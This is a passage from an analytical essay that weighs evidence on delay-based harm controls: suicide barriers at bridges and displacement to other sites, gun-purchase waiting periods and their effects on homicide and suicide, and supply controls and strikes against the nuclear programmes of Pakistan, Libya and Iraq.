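The net probably caused most of the fall in deaths, though perhaps not all of it. Deaths at the bridge peaked in 2013 and were already declining before the work began. Shin and colleagues could not adjust for the wider trend in suicide or for the pandemic. The bridge authority's *January 2024 Update on the Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Deterrent System* counts 14 deaths in 2023, so deaths in the first full year with the net were 43% lower than in the year before, instead of 73% lower. However, much of the net was presumably in place during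 2023, which may be why deaths were already so low that year.

Fewer people may also be coming to the bridge in crisis. Maxwell describes the 94 interventions in 2025 as roughly half the annual average. That is true of the construction years, when there were about 173 a year, but between 2000 and 2018 the average was about 99. Interventions are also hard to interpret because they rise when staff become more alert. *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*, a study from South Korea, also found that after a barrier was installed, deaths at the bridge fell by 74% and fewer people at risk came to it. People who stay away from a bridge may be safe at home or may have gone elsewhere, and the bridge's records can't show which.

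Other barriers have had effects of about the same size at their own sites. In *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings*, a survey of 15 Swiss sites, barriers and nets together cut deaths by 72%, and nets alone cut them by 77%. Incomplete barriers are less reliable. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* examined four bridges in three countries. Deaths fell sharply at two bridges, with ratios of 0.37 and 0.26. The ratios at the other two were 1.30 and 1.49, but neither change was statistically significant. A barrier can therefore have a very high leak share even at its own site.

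### Whether deaths move to other sites

The best evidence on displacement comes from Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*. They found 17 studies that had counted deaths at other sites as well as at the protected one, and pooled the 16 that involved restricting access. Most concerned bridges, and all came from high-income countries. For barriers and similar measures used alone, the pooled incidence rate ratios were:

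| Deaths counted | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At more distant sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At sites of another or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| By the same method, at all sites | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| By other methods | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
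| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

The 91% fall at the protected sites may be somewhat overestimated. Too and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and the fall was 82% in the four studies where they could account for population size. The 1.19 may indicate displacement, though the interval is wide. But the 0.77 includes any deaths by the same method that moved to other sites, so the 23% fall in deaths by that method already accounts for them.

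An earlier, less encouraging meta-analysis by some of the same researchers found the 44% rise at other sites and the 28% net fall mentioned earlier. If its figures all describe the same set of deaths, displacement cancelled about 41% of the gain. Too and colleagues say the rise came mostly from one study of a bridge in Toronto. The Toronto researchers later added more years of data and found no change at other sites. The newer meta-analysis is therefore more reliable, but even the older one gives a leak share well below 1.

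People may not move to another site, because one bridge isn't a simple replacement for another. In *A Tale of two Bridges*, Seiden and Spence compared the Golden Gate Bridge with the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, which is less than six miles away and the same height. Far fewer people had died at the Bay Bridge. It was built without a footway, which must explain part of the difference, but reputation probably also matters. Too and colleagues cite an Australian study in which more than 70% of the people who died at well-known sites lived over 5 kilometres away. They suggest that people choose such places for their reputation or personal meaning.

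This explanation can hold even when intent lasts. Someone who crosses a city to reach a particular bridge has stayed determined for at least the length of the journey. If the bridge is closed, that person may not attempt suicide elsewhere because no other place is acceptable to them, even if the wish to die lasts for weeks. Low displacement is therefore weak evidence that suicidal intent has a short half-life.

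### Why the total hardly moves

A barrier at one site can have only a small effect on a region's total suicides. In Australian studies that Too and colleagues cite, the method used at the site accounted for about 5% of all suicides. A 23% fall in those deaths lowers the total by a little over 1%, for a ratio of about 0.99. The confidence interval around the ratio of 0.97 for all suicides runs from a 17% fall to a 14% rise, which is too wide to show whether barriers had an effect of that size.

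A somewhat larger study would not help either. Even if only chance made the counts vary, a study would have to cover nearly 120,000 suicides in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of just over 1%. That is more than twice the number of suicides in the United States in 2022. Purtle and colleagues warn that studies of suicide policy are often too small to detect real effects, which leads researchers to conclude wrongly that a policy failed.

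*Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* reports that after Washington, DC put up a fence on the Ellington Bridge in 1986, deaths there fell from 3.7 a year to 0.2, while deaths at the nearby Taft Bridge went from 1.7 to 2.0. Suicides across the city fell from 76.4 a year to 71.6, slightly more than the fall at the Ellington Bridge. But a difference of about five a year between the two periods could easily arise by chance, so the city total is consistent both with no displacement and with everyone having switched to another place or method.

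Deaths by a single method are easier to study, and a barrier in Melbourne, Australia seems to have had a clear effect on them. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* found that the statewide rate for the method was 65% lower than the earlier trend predicted. In the raw figures, the method's share of all suicides in the state fell by only about a fifth, from 4.6% before the barrier to 3.6% after it. Most of the 65% depends on the assumption that deaths would otherwise have kept rising.

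Small numbers also make it hard to rule out switching to another method. If the blocked method accounts for 5% of suicides and falls by 23%, a 1.2% rise in all other methods would cancel the gain. Too and colleagues estimate that suicides by other methods rose 4%, with an interval from a 10% fall to a 22% rise. They conclude that the displacement argument is "likely to be false". Their data support that conclusion for movement between sites, but are far too imprecise to show whether people switch methods. Better evidence on switching methods comes from following individuals, as Seiden did, and from the larger changes in gas and pesticides, where some people switched but deaths still fell overall.

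### If everyone tried another method

A barrier can save lives even if nobody changes their mind. In their cost study, Whitmer and Woods assumed that everyone stopped by a Golden Gate barrier would try another method. They still found that the barrier would save lives, because the alternatives are less deadly on average.

The actual results allow a rough update. With the net in place, deaths at the bridge have averaged 6 a year instead of 30, a fall of 24. If all 24 people try another method, half of them survive, and an eighth of the survivors later die by suicide, in line with Whitmer and Woods, the net saves between 10 and 11 lives a year, or about 210 over 20 years. The net cost $224 million before maintenance, or a little over $1 million per life saved, far less than the $10 million or more that American transport planners assign to a prevented death. If only half of the 24 try another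 method, the net saves about 17 lives a year and the cost falls to about $650,000 per life.

Those figures depend on how many people die at a site before it has a barrier. In September 2026, two US senators cited the Golden Gate results when they proposed federal grants for barriers at other bridges, buildings and stations (Maxwell, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*). Few of those places will have 30 deaths a year. The Swiss sites averaged about 1.5 deaths a year before their barriers and 0.4 after, so each barrier prevented roughly one death a year at its site. To match the Golden Gate net's cost per life, a barrier at such a site would have to cost about $10 million.

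## Waiting periods for buying guns

Under a waiting period, a gun buyer picks a gun, passes a background check and pays, then has to come back some days later to collect it. The law refuses nobody who is eligible, and the gun is just as deadly after the wait. A waiting period is the closest thing to a policy of delay alone, because it changes only the date the buyer gets the gun, whereas a pesticide ban changes the product and a bridge net closes the route for good.

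*Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that in January 2024 six US states and the District of Columbia had a waiting period for all guns, and four more states had one for certain types, such as handguns. The waits run from 3 to 14 days. Some states require buyers to get a permit first, which also takes time. Between February 1994 and November 1998, a federal law, the Brady Act, imposed a five-day wait on handgun sales in states without equivalent rules. An instant computer check then replaced the federal wait, and many states dropped their waits.

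Critics object that a wait leaves people defenceless when they need a gun at once. The gun-control campaign group Giffords cites an analysis of nearly a million first-time buyers in California that found no homicides among the buyers or the people they lived with during the ten-day wait. At a homicide rate of 8 or 9 per 100,000 adults a year, we would expect only about two killings among a million buyers in ten days, so finding none is not very surprising. But the result still suggests that few people are killed because they have to wait for a gun.

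### Who gets past the wait

The most obvious gap in waiting periods is that they don't cover guns people already own. *Handgun purchasing characteristics and firearm suicide risk* examined two age groups of Californian handgun buyers who later died by firearm suicide. Half of the younger group died more than 1.5 years after the purchase, and half of the older group more than 2.3 years after. Only about a quarter died within roughly the first four months. California's waiting period may have prevented some deaths in the first few days, so early deaths could be more common in places without one. On the other hand, the figures leave out people who used a relative's gun and never bought their own.

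Buyers can also avoid the wait by buying privately. Ludwig and Cook, in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence*, estimated that about 40% of gun transfers took place outside licensed dealers, in a market with almost no regulation. Juveniles and criminals got most of their guns there. A waiting period at licensed dealers should therefore hinder habitual criminals less than ordinary buyers.

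People can also drive to a state without a waiting period, but this is harder for handguns. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, point out that people have to buy handguns in the state where they live. Anyone who wants to buy one in another state would need a seller willing to ignore that rule. The rule doesn't cover rifles and shotguns, so people can legally cross the border to buy those.

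### Homicides since 1970

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied every change in state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. It compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states, a method called difference-in-differences.

On this comparison, waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 28%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so there is no sign that killers switched weapons. Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods prevented about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 jurisdictions that had them in 2014, and that extending the policy to the rest would prevent another 910 a year.

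A 17% fall in gun homicides is large for a rule that people can get around in so many ways. For a waiting period to have that effect, at least one gun homicide in six would have to involve a gun recently bought from a dealer by someone whom a few days' wait would have deterred, unless the wait also reduced the flow of guns from shops to criminals.

The result holds up fairly well when the model gives each state its own long-term trend, though with the full set of control variables the estimated fall shrinks to about 12%. The fall is also smaller when every state counts equally instead of in proportion to its population. A little worryingly, gun homicides were already about 7% lower in the year before a wait took effect than in earlier years, relative to other states. That difference is not statistically significant, and Luca and colleagues regard the timing as support for their conclusion,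 because the clear drop comes only after adoption. But homicides may have been falling in these states anyway.

### Two studies of the Brady Act

States may adopt waiting periods for reasons connected with crime, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the waiting periods themselves. The Brady Act allows a better test because it imposed a wait on states that hadn't chosen one. Luca and colleagues identified 19 states that gained a waiting period this way. Using data from 1990 to 1998, they again found that gun homicides fell by 17%.

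Ludwig and Cook had studied the same law in 2000 and found no clear effect on homicide. They compared the 32 states that became subject to the law with the other 18 states and the District of Columbia, over the four years before and the four years after it took effect.

The two teams disagree partly because they counted different states as affected. Tennessee, for example, already had a 15-day wait, and Nebraska was exempt, but Ludwig and Cook put both in the affected group. By Luca and colleagues' count, 13 of the 32 states in that group gained no new waiting period. Ignoring differences in population, if a wait cut gun homicides by 17% in the other 19 states and changed nothing in the 13, the average fall across all 32 would be about 10%, which is much harder to detect.

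The teams also treated background checks differently. Ludwig and Cook's main estimate covers the whole act, including checks, while Luca and colleagues tried to isolate the wait. In Luca and colleagues' simplest model of the Brady years, the estimated fall in gun homicides is 10% and not statistically significant. Adjusting for background checks raises the estimate to 16% and makes it significant.

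In Ludwig and Cook's data, gun homicides fell by 0.24 per 100,000 adults, relative to the comparison states, in states that gained a longer wait, and rose by 0.67 in five states that gained only a background check. The gap of 0.91 is about 15% of the typical rate at the time, close to Luca and colleagues' result. But neither the fall nor the rise is statistically significant, and most of the gap comes from the rise in those five states, which could have many causes.

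A study that finds no clear effect can still be compatible with a large effect. One of Ludwig and Cook's models gives a range from a 28% fall in gun homicides to a 12% rise, which includes a 17% fall. Another estimates a 1% fall, and its range excludes any fall greater than 14%. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, although Ludwig and Cook's results point to a smaller effect.

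Both studies could also understate the benefit. Ludwig and Cook warn that guns from shops in the affected states turned up in crimes elsewhere. If the act reduced that flow, it would have lowered homicides in the comparison states too.

Later studies have not settled the question. Edwards and colleagues found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides but not homicides between 1990 and 2013 (reported in Medical Xpress, 2018).

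### The buying surge of 2012–13

Koenig and Schindler studied delays without relying on changes in the law. After the presidential election and the Sandy Hook school shooting in late 2012, Americans bought guns in record numbers, partly because they feared new restrictions. Koenig and Schindler compared states that already had waiting periods or permit requirements with states that allowed immediate purchase. Over six months, handgun sales in the states with delays were 14% lower than if they had risen as much as in the other states. There was no comparable gap in Google searches for guns. People in both groups of states seem to have been equally interested in buying, but fewer of those who faced a delay went through with it.

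Someone who expects to keep a gun for years has little reason to abandon the purchase over a wait of a few days. Koenig and Schindler therefore infer that many of the people deterred by waiting periods were acting on impulse.

*Impulse purchases, gun ownership, and homicides* (2023) found that homicide rates were about 2% lower in the states with delays. An earlier working paper version estimated a 3% difference, all of it in gun homicides, and calculated that delays in every state would have saved about 280 lives in the six months. The extra killings in states without delays often followed arguments, and most of the extra female victims died at home, which suggests domestic violence.

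Many of the killers may have had no plan to hurt anyone when they bought the gun. In such cases a delay saves a life by keeping a gun out of a home where a quarrel breaks out weeks or months later. The formula in the first section leaves out these deaths because it covers only people who already intend harm.

The 2% figure is compatible with Luca and colleagues' 17%, because it measures only the effect of one surge in sales, and the total effect of a waiting period could be larger. It also doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the comparison includes states where buyers need a permit. Getting one can involve a fee, paperwork and a trip to the sheriff's office, which may have deterred some people, rather than the wait.

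### How much waits reduce suicide

The case for a wait is simpler with suicide, because a suicidal crisis often lasts only hours. Three recent studies used county-level death records: *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023), *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) and *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026). The table lists their main estimates beside the older ones.

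| Study | Years | Change in gun suicides | Change in suicides by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and Cook, people aged 55 and over | 1990–1997 | −6% | +3%, not significant |
| Luca and colleagues, without state trends | 1977–2014 | −7% | −1%, not significant |
| Luca and colleagues, with state trends | 1977–2014 | −1%, not significant | +5%, borderline |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1987–2019 | −3% | No clear change |
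| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | −5% | All suicides: −2% |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | −12% | No overall rise |

Luca and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on the model. With fewer control variables and no state trends, gun suicides fall by as much as 11%. With more controls and state trends, the fall almost disappears, and a rise in suicides by other methods offsets any that remains. Suicide may already have been falling faster in the states that adopted waits. But state trends can also absorb part of a real effect if it builds up slowly, so the truth may lie between the two estimates.

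Another problem, identified by Donohue and colleagues, is that the traditional version of difference-in-differences sometimes compares states that adopt a waiting period with states that already have one. This can distort the result if the effect varies between states or over time. On similar data, they estimated a 7% fall in gun suicides with the traditional method and a 3.3% fall with a method that avoids those comparisons. Luca and colleagues used the traditional method, so their homicide estimate could be too high for the same reason, although Donohue and colleagues tested only suicides.

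The 12% estimate from Hadah and colleagues deserves less weight. They report a fall of 25 gun suicides per 100,000 people aged 55 and over, or 40%, which implies a starting rate above 60. Ludwig and Cook's figures imply a rate of about 15 for the same age group in the 1990s. Hadah and colleagues also found that when states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Repealing a waiting period can't easily explain the rise in suicides by other methods, so something else was probably raising suicide rates in those states.

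Researchers also disagree about who benefits. Donohue and colleagues found the clearest effect among people aged 21 to 34, whose gun suicides fell by 6.1%, and no significant effect in older groups. Ludwig and Cook found a significant fall only among people aged 55 and over. Their result suggests that the wait, rather than the background check, caused the fall. Gun suicides in that age group fell by 1.03 per 100,000 in states that gained a longer wait, and by only 0.17 in states that gained the check alone. However, only five states gained the check alone, and the confidence intervals overlap.

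### The fifty-mile test

Arnold and Priestley tested directly whether people avoid a waiting period by going to another state. They measured how far each county was from the nearest state without a waiting period, a distance that can change when a neighbouring state adopts or repeals one. They also adjusted for demographic differences and other state gun laws, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary from a university data archive.

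Waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. The reduction came from counties more than 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, and there was no statistically significant fall in counties closer than that.

This is the most direct evidence of leakage in the gun studies, but it doesn't show how people got past the wait. Some may have bought a rifle or shotgun across the border, or a handgun from a private seller. Border counties may also differ from others in ways the adjustments miss, such as how many households already have a gun. The lack of a significant fall near the border doesn't prove the effect there was zero.

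The result contrasts with the bridge studies, which found little sign that people went to other sites instead. The difference makes sense if people do cross the border for guns, because a gun from the next state is much the same as a local one, while another bridge may not mean the same to the person.

But most of the leakage must come from somewhere other than the border. Suppose the half-life of intent is one day. A five-day wait would then outlast the intent of 97% of the people it delayed, so a 5% fall in gun suicides means that it delayed only about 5% of those who would have died, a leak share of roughly 0.95. If the half-life were 30 days instead, only 11% of the people delayed would lose their intent during the wait, and the same 5% fall would require the wait to delay nearly half of those who would have died. The California figures make that unlikely, since most of those buyers had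 owned their gun for months or years. Waiting periods therefore seem to work well on the few people they delay.

Some people may also switch to other methods. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides with no switching should reduce total suicides by 2.5 to 3%. The measured fall of 2% would mean that switching offset between a fifth and a third of the reduction, although rounding alone could explain the difference.

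Arnold and Priestley estimate that a waiting period in every state would have prevented about 870 gun suicides in 2019, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025). About 740 of these would have been in the states that adopted one. The other 130 would have been in border counties of states that already had a waiting period, where the law would start to work once the neighbouring state had one too. About 15% of the benefit would therefore go to places that can't get it by changing their own law.

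### RAND's rating

In January 2026 the research organisation RAND (2026) released the final scheduled edition of its review of gun policy, which covers 207 studies and 18 types of law. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. RAND's highest rating, above both of these, is "supportive".

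These ratings describe confidence that an effect exists, not how large it is. The rating for gun suicides seems fair, because most of the studies agree on the direction of the effect, though not on its size. The homicide ratings are odd because the evidence is rated stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, yet a waiting period for guns can hardly prevent killings committed without them. This difference presumably reflects which outcomes the better studies measured. A moderate rating also looks a little generous when neither Ludwig and Cook nor Edwards and colleagues found a clear effect on homicide.

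Even if waiting periods save lives, the evidence doesn't show how much of the gain comes from delay itself. A wait can give a crisis time to pass, put some people off buying a gun, or give the authorities longer to finish a background check. Giffords reports that more than 3,500 ineligible people a year get guns because dealers may complete a sale after three days even if the check is unfinished. A longer wait would catch some of them. The Brady Act introduced waits and checks together in many states, and permit systems can combine all three effects. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, modelled six classes of gun law. They found that the effects of individual laws were generally small and uncertain, but that moving from the most permissive set to the most restrictive was associated with 20% fewer gun deaths.

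In Luca and colleagues' estimates without state trends, gun suicides were about 8% lower one year after a wait took effect and 7% lower after four years or more. This quick, level effect fits a cooling-off period better than a slow decline in the number of guns. RAND found that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, so a law that gradually reduced ownership might save more lives each year than the last. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the yearly estimates are imprecise and Koenig and Schindler's results suggest that lost sales can also matter within months. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to link each death to the gun's purchase date, as the California study did for suicides, and compare states with and without a wait.

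## Supply controls on nuclear weapon programmes

A delay of a few days can outlast a suicidal crisis, but it makes no difference to a government that wants nuclear weapons. Libya pursued them from 1970 to 2003. When intent lasts that long, a control has to delay the government by years, or someone has to use the delay to change the government's mind.

### What a programme needs and how suppliers restrict it

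*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making the fissile material as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. This material is either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Most recent programmes have tried to make the uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate one form of uranium from another. A government also needs specialised equipment and people who can make it work.

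The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its members from exporting nuclear items to states without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can monitor the items. Control of the trade then began to shift to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The group, which had 45 members by 2009, agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them, and each member applies these through its own laws (US NNSA, *Nuclear Suppliers Group & Regimes*).

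These controls can fail in several ways. Countries outside the group can sell what they like, members enforce the rules unevenly, and a buyer can divert goods supplied for peaceful use. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports that such diversion played a prominent role in the known cases of proliferation, and it counts all of those cases as export control failures. But the known cases can't include programmes that were abandoned because nobody would supply them.

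The controls also cause political disputes. Developing states complain that the controls infringe a right to peaceful technology. China, itself a member of the group, has proposed UN resolutions on the subject, which passed with growing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024, according to SIPRI (2025).

Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that supply controls became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when suppliers expanded their control lists and began to enforce them seriously. Pakistan, Libya and Iraq all started their programmes well before then, and much of their history is therefore evidence about weak controls.

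### Pakistan

Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972 and pursued both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Outside pressure obstructed its attempt to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. But A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, had gained access to the centrifuge technology of Urenco, a European enrichment company. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how that technology reached Pakistan, which built a network to buy the equipment abroad. By most accounts, Pakistan could assemble a weapon by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

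It is hard to say how much of that time the controls added. By Hymans's figures, countries that started before 1970 took about seven years on average. At that pace, Pakistan would have had a bomb around 1979, roughly eight to ten years earlier than it did. Supplier restrictions probably explain part of the delay, but Pakistan also had less industry than most of the earlier nuclear powers.

Other governments gained little from the delay. In the 1980s the United States waived sanctions on Pakistan because it wanted the country's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bell (2023) does list Pakistan among the successes of American policy, but only because the US struck deals to keep Pakistan from openly declaring its arsenal, which is a much weaker result than preventing the bomb.

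Khan then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a country that had got round the controls became a supplier itself. Braun and Chyba call this kind of trade between developing countries "second-tier proliferation" and see it as a strong challenge to controls that rely on the traditional suppliers. Khan might have sold the technology even if Pakistan had bought its equipment openly, so we can't blame the controls for his network. But any estimate of what the controls achieved in Pakistan should allow for these later sales.

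### Libya

Libya had plenty of money but very few nuclear engineers. In 1970 it tried to buy a finished weapon from China. Three years later, the French government blocked a company from selling Libya enrichment equipment, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*.

Braut-Hegghammer's half of *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. Tighter regulation and Libya's aggressive foreign policy made suppliers hard to find in the 1980s, and Libyan officials described the project in those years as "dwindling". But when Khan offered them enrichment technology in 1984, they turned it down because they didn't think they could use it, so lack of skill was a bigger obstacle at that point than lack of supply.

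In 1991 Libya agreed to buy a centrifuge plant from Khan after all. The next year, the United Nations banned flights and arms sales to Libya for refusing to hand over two suspects in the bombing of a Pan Am airliner, and Khan's network couldn't deliver. In 1997 Libya placed a much larger order of 10,000 centrifuges for $100 million to $200 million. A plant of that size could have enriched enough uranium for several bombs a year.

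The sanctions therefore seem to have delayed Libya's programme by about five years, although the regime did not decide to step it up until 1995, so some of the delay may have been its own choice. The sanctions were a response to terrorism, not to Libya's nuclear work. The controls meant to stop the 1997 order worked poorly. Blackford (2005) found that Malaysia and South Africa, where parts of the network operated, had not adequately implemented export controls. In October 2003 the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts, and that December Libya announced that it was giving up the programme.

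International inspectors thought Libya was three to four years from starting the plant, and Libya still had to find people to run it. Libyan officials claimed they had been five years from a weapon, an estimate Braut-Hegghammer calls clearly unrealistic in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. She seems to have become more sceptical over time. Her 2013 paper describes the programme as rapidly approaching the operational stage, while *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) concludes that it never got close to a weapon. Scientists often didn't turn up for work, and staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. Hymans adds that inspectors found much of the imported equipment still in its packing crates.

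During the delay, a failing economy, coup attempts and an Islamist uprising strengthened the Libyan officials who wanted better relations with the West. Talks over the airliner bombing began in 1998 and grew into the negotiations that ended the programme. The sanctions gained five valuable years only if Libya could have learned to run the first plant by 2003 had Khan delivered it in 1992. Libya's record makes that doubtful, and the plant might have sat in its crates then as well.

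### Iraq and the Osirak strike

One supplier restriction on Iraq clearly mattered. In the mid-1970s Iraq wanted a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it a much less suitable research reactor, known as Osirak. Israel bombed Osirak on 7 June 1981, before it started up.

An air strike, like a supply control, closes off one route to a bomb. People have studied what Iraq did after Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in unusual detail, but they disagree widely about how long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, also credits the strike with a long delay. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) argues that it caused no substantial delay.

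Much of the disagreement is about how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The CIA estimated that it might produce 1 kilogram a year. Jeremy Tamsett, who has made the most careful case that the strike worked, estimated 25 kilograms. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection. Reiter doubts Iraq could have evaded them, since French technicians worked at the site and France could have cut off the fuel.

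Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the strike on Osirak forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Hymans puts the cost at only $1 billion over ten years, so the size of the expansion is uncertain, though nobody seems to doubt that the programme grew.

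Whether Iraq already had a weapons programme in 1981 is less clear. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but this comes from the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability several colleagues and inspectors have questioned. If Hamza is wrong, Israel's 1981 strike may have prompted the weapons programme it was meant to prevent.

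The new programme was also harder to monitor. Inspectors would have visited Osirak regularly, but Iraq hid its enrichment work from them for a decade. This resembles the later Sri Lankan pesticide bans, after which people seem to have switched to a more dangerous substitute.

By 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the programme, expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer concluded in a 2016 essay that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it hadn't invaded Kuwait. Export controls had done little to hold back the programme, since Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany in the late 1980s.

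Hymans thinks Iraq was nowhere near a bomb, because Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, had wrecked the programme. In 1987 the head of the centrifuge team thought he needed two years to get a centrifuge running, but was afraid to ask for more than one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and an expensive part cracked on its first test. Iraq had still produced no weapons-grade uranium when the Gulf War began in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the programme was chaotic but thinks it was starting to recover.

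The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear programme. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that the 1981 strike delayed Iraq just long enough for them to do so. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a weapon by 1991 even without the strike, because it hadn't solved other problems of weapon design. Even if Pollack is right, Israel couldn't have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later. Still, a longer programme leaves more time for a war, a coup or a change of policy to end it, and these count much like an arrest in the first section's formula.

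In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that whether a similar strike would work elsewhere depends on how advanced the country's programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that can already make fissile material may speed up its programme. This is plausible, but the brief counts only three targeted attacks on nuclear sites: in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

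### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans's main evidence is a comparison of every country that launched a dedicated weapons project before and after 1970.

| Projects launched | Number | Got a bomb | Average time for those that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Of the seven later projects that had not produced a bomb, Hymans counted six as failures and Iran as undecided in 2012. If Iran is left out, a gap in success rates this large would arise by chance about once in 90 times. Technology was spreading over this period, which should have made the later projects faster.

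Hymans gives export controls some of the credit but says the slowdown began at least 20 years before the controls became strict. Money doesn't explain the slowdown either, because China succeeded while very poor, and Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil wealth. He blames management. The early projects mostly gave their scientists some independence, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, while many later rulers relied on threats and bribes, which left staff demoralised and afraid to report problems.

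The timing is a good argument against giving controls most of the credit, although individual governments were refusing sales well before the 1990s, as France did to Libya in 1973. Controls and bad management can also add to each other's delays, because a badly run project loses more time when it has to smuggle its parts or make them itself. It may therefore be impossible to divide the ten extra years between management and controls.

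The value of controls depends heavily on how many of the ten extra years they caused. Suppose governments' intent to build a bomb has a half-life of 15 years. If controls caused all ten extra years, 37% of the governments they delayed would give up in that time, compared with 9% if controls caused only two. The 15 years is a guess, since no one has measured how long governments go on wanting a bomb. Even if a government never gives up, delay shortens the time it has the bomb.

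Kemp (2014) is more pessimistic about controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he concludes from the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 had built one without help, but notes that controls still delay states. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp as finding that 14 countries needed "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

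Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, which would mean the technology was getting easier just as the projects Hymans studied were taking longer. Part of the explanation may be that Kemp and Hymans studied different countries. Kemp's sample includes Italy and Sweden, which had capable engineers and never built a bomb. Hymans looked only at countries that tried to build one, and since 1970 many of those have had weak institutions. Also, a government with a working centrifuge still has to build a plant full of them and then a weapon.

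Kemp partly accepts Hymans's point. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose own institutions held them back, and says that technology barriers can make these institutional problems worse. He expects this to apply to only a small subset of future cases. The subset may be small relative to all countries that could build centrifuges, but it could include a large share of the governments that want a bomb.

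Kemp concludes that governments should concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. Most countries able to build them have not done so, which he attributes to their ties to other countries and the stigma attached to the bomb. On this view, supply controls are useful mainly because they give diplomats time.

### Governments that never start

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that the threat of sanctions has deterred governments from starting nuclear weapon programmes since the late 1970s, when the US Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. Over the same period, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. His evidence is a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

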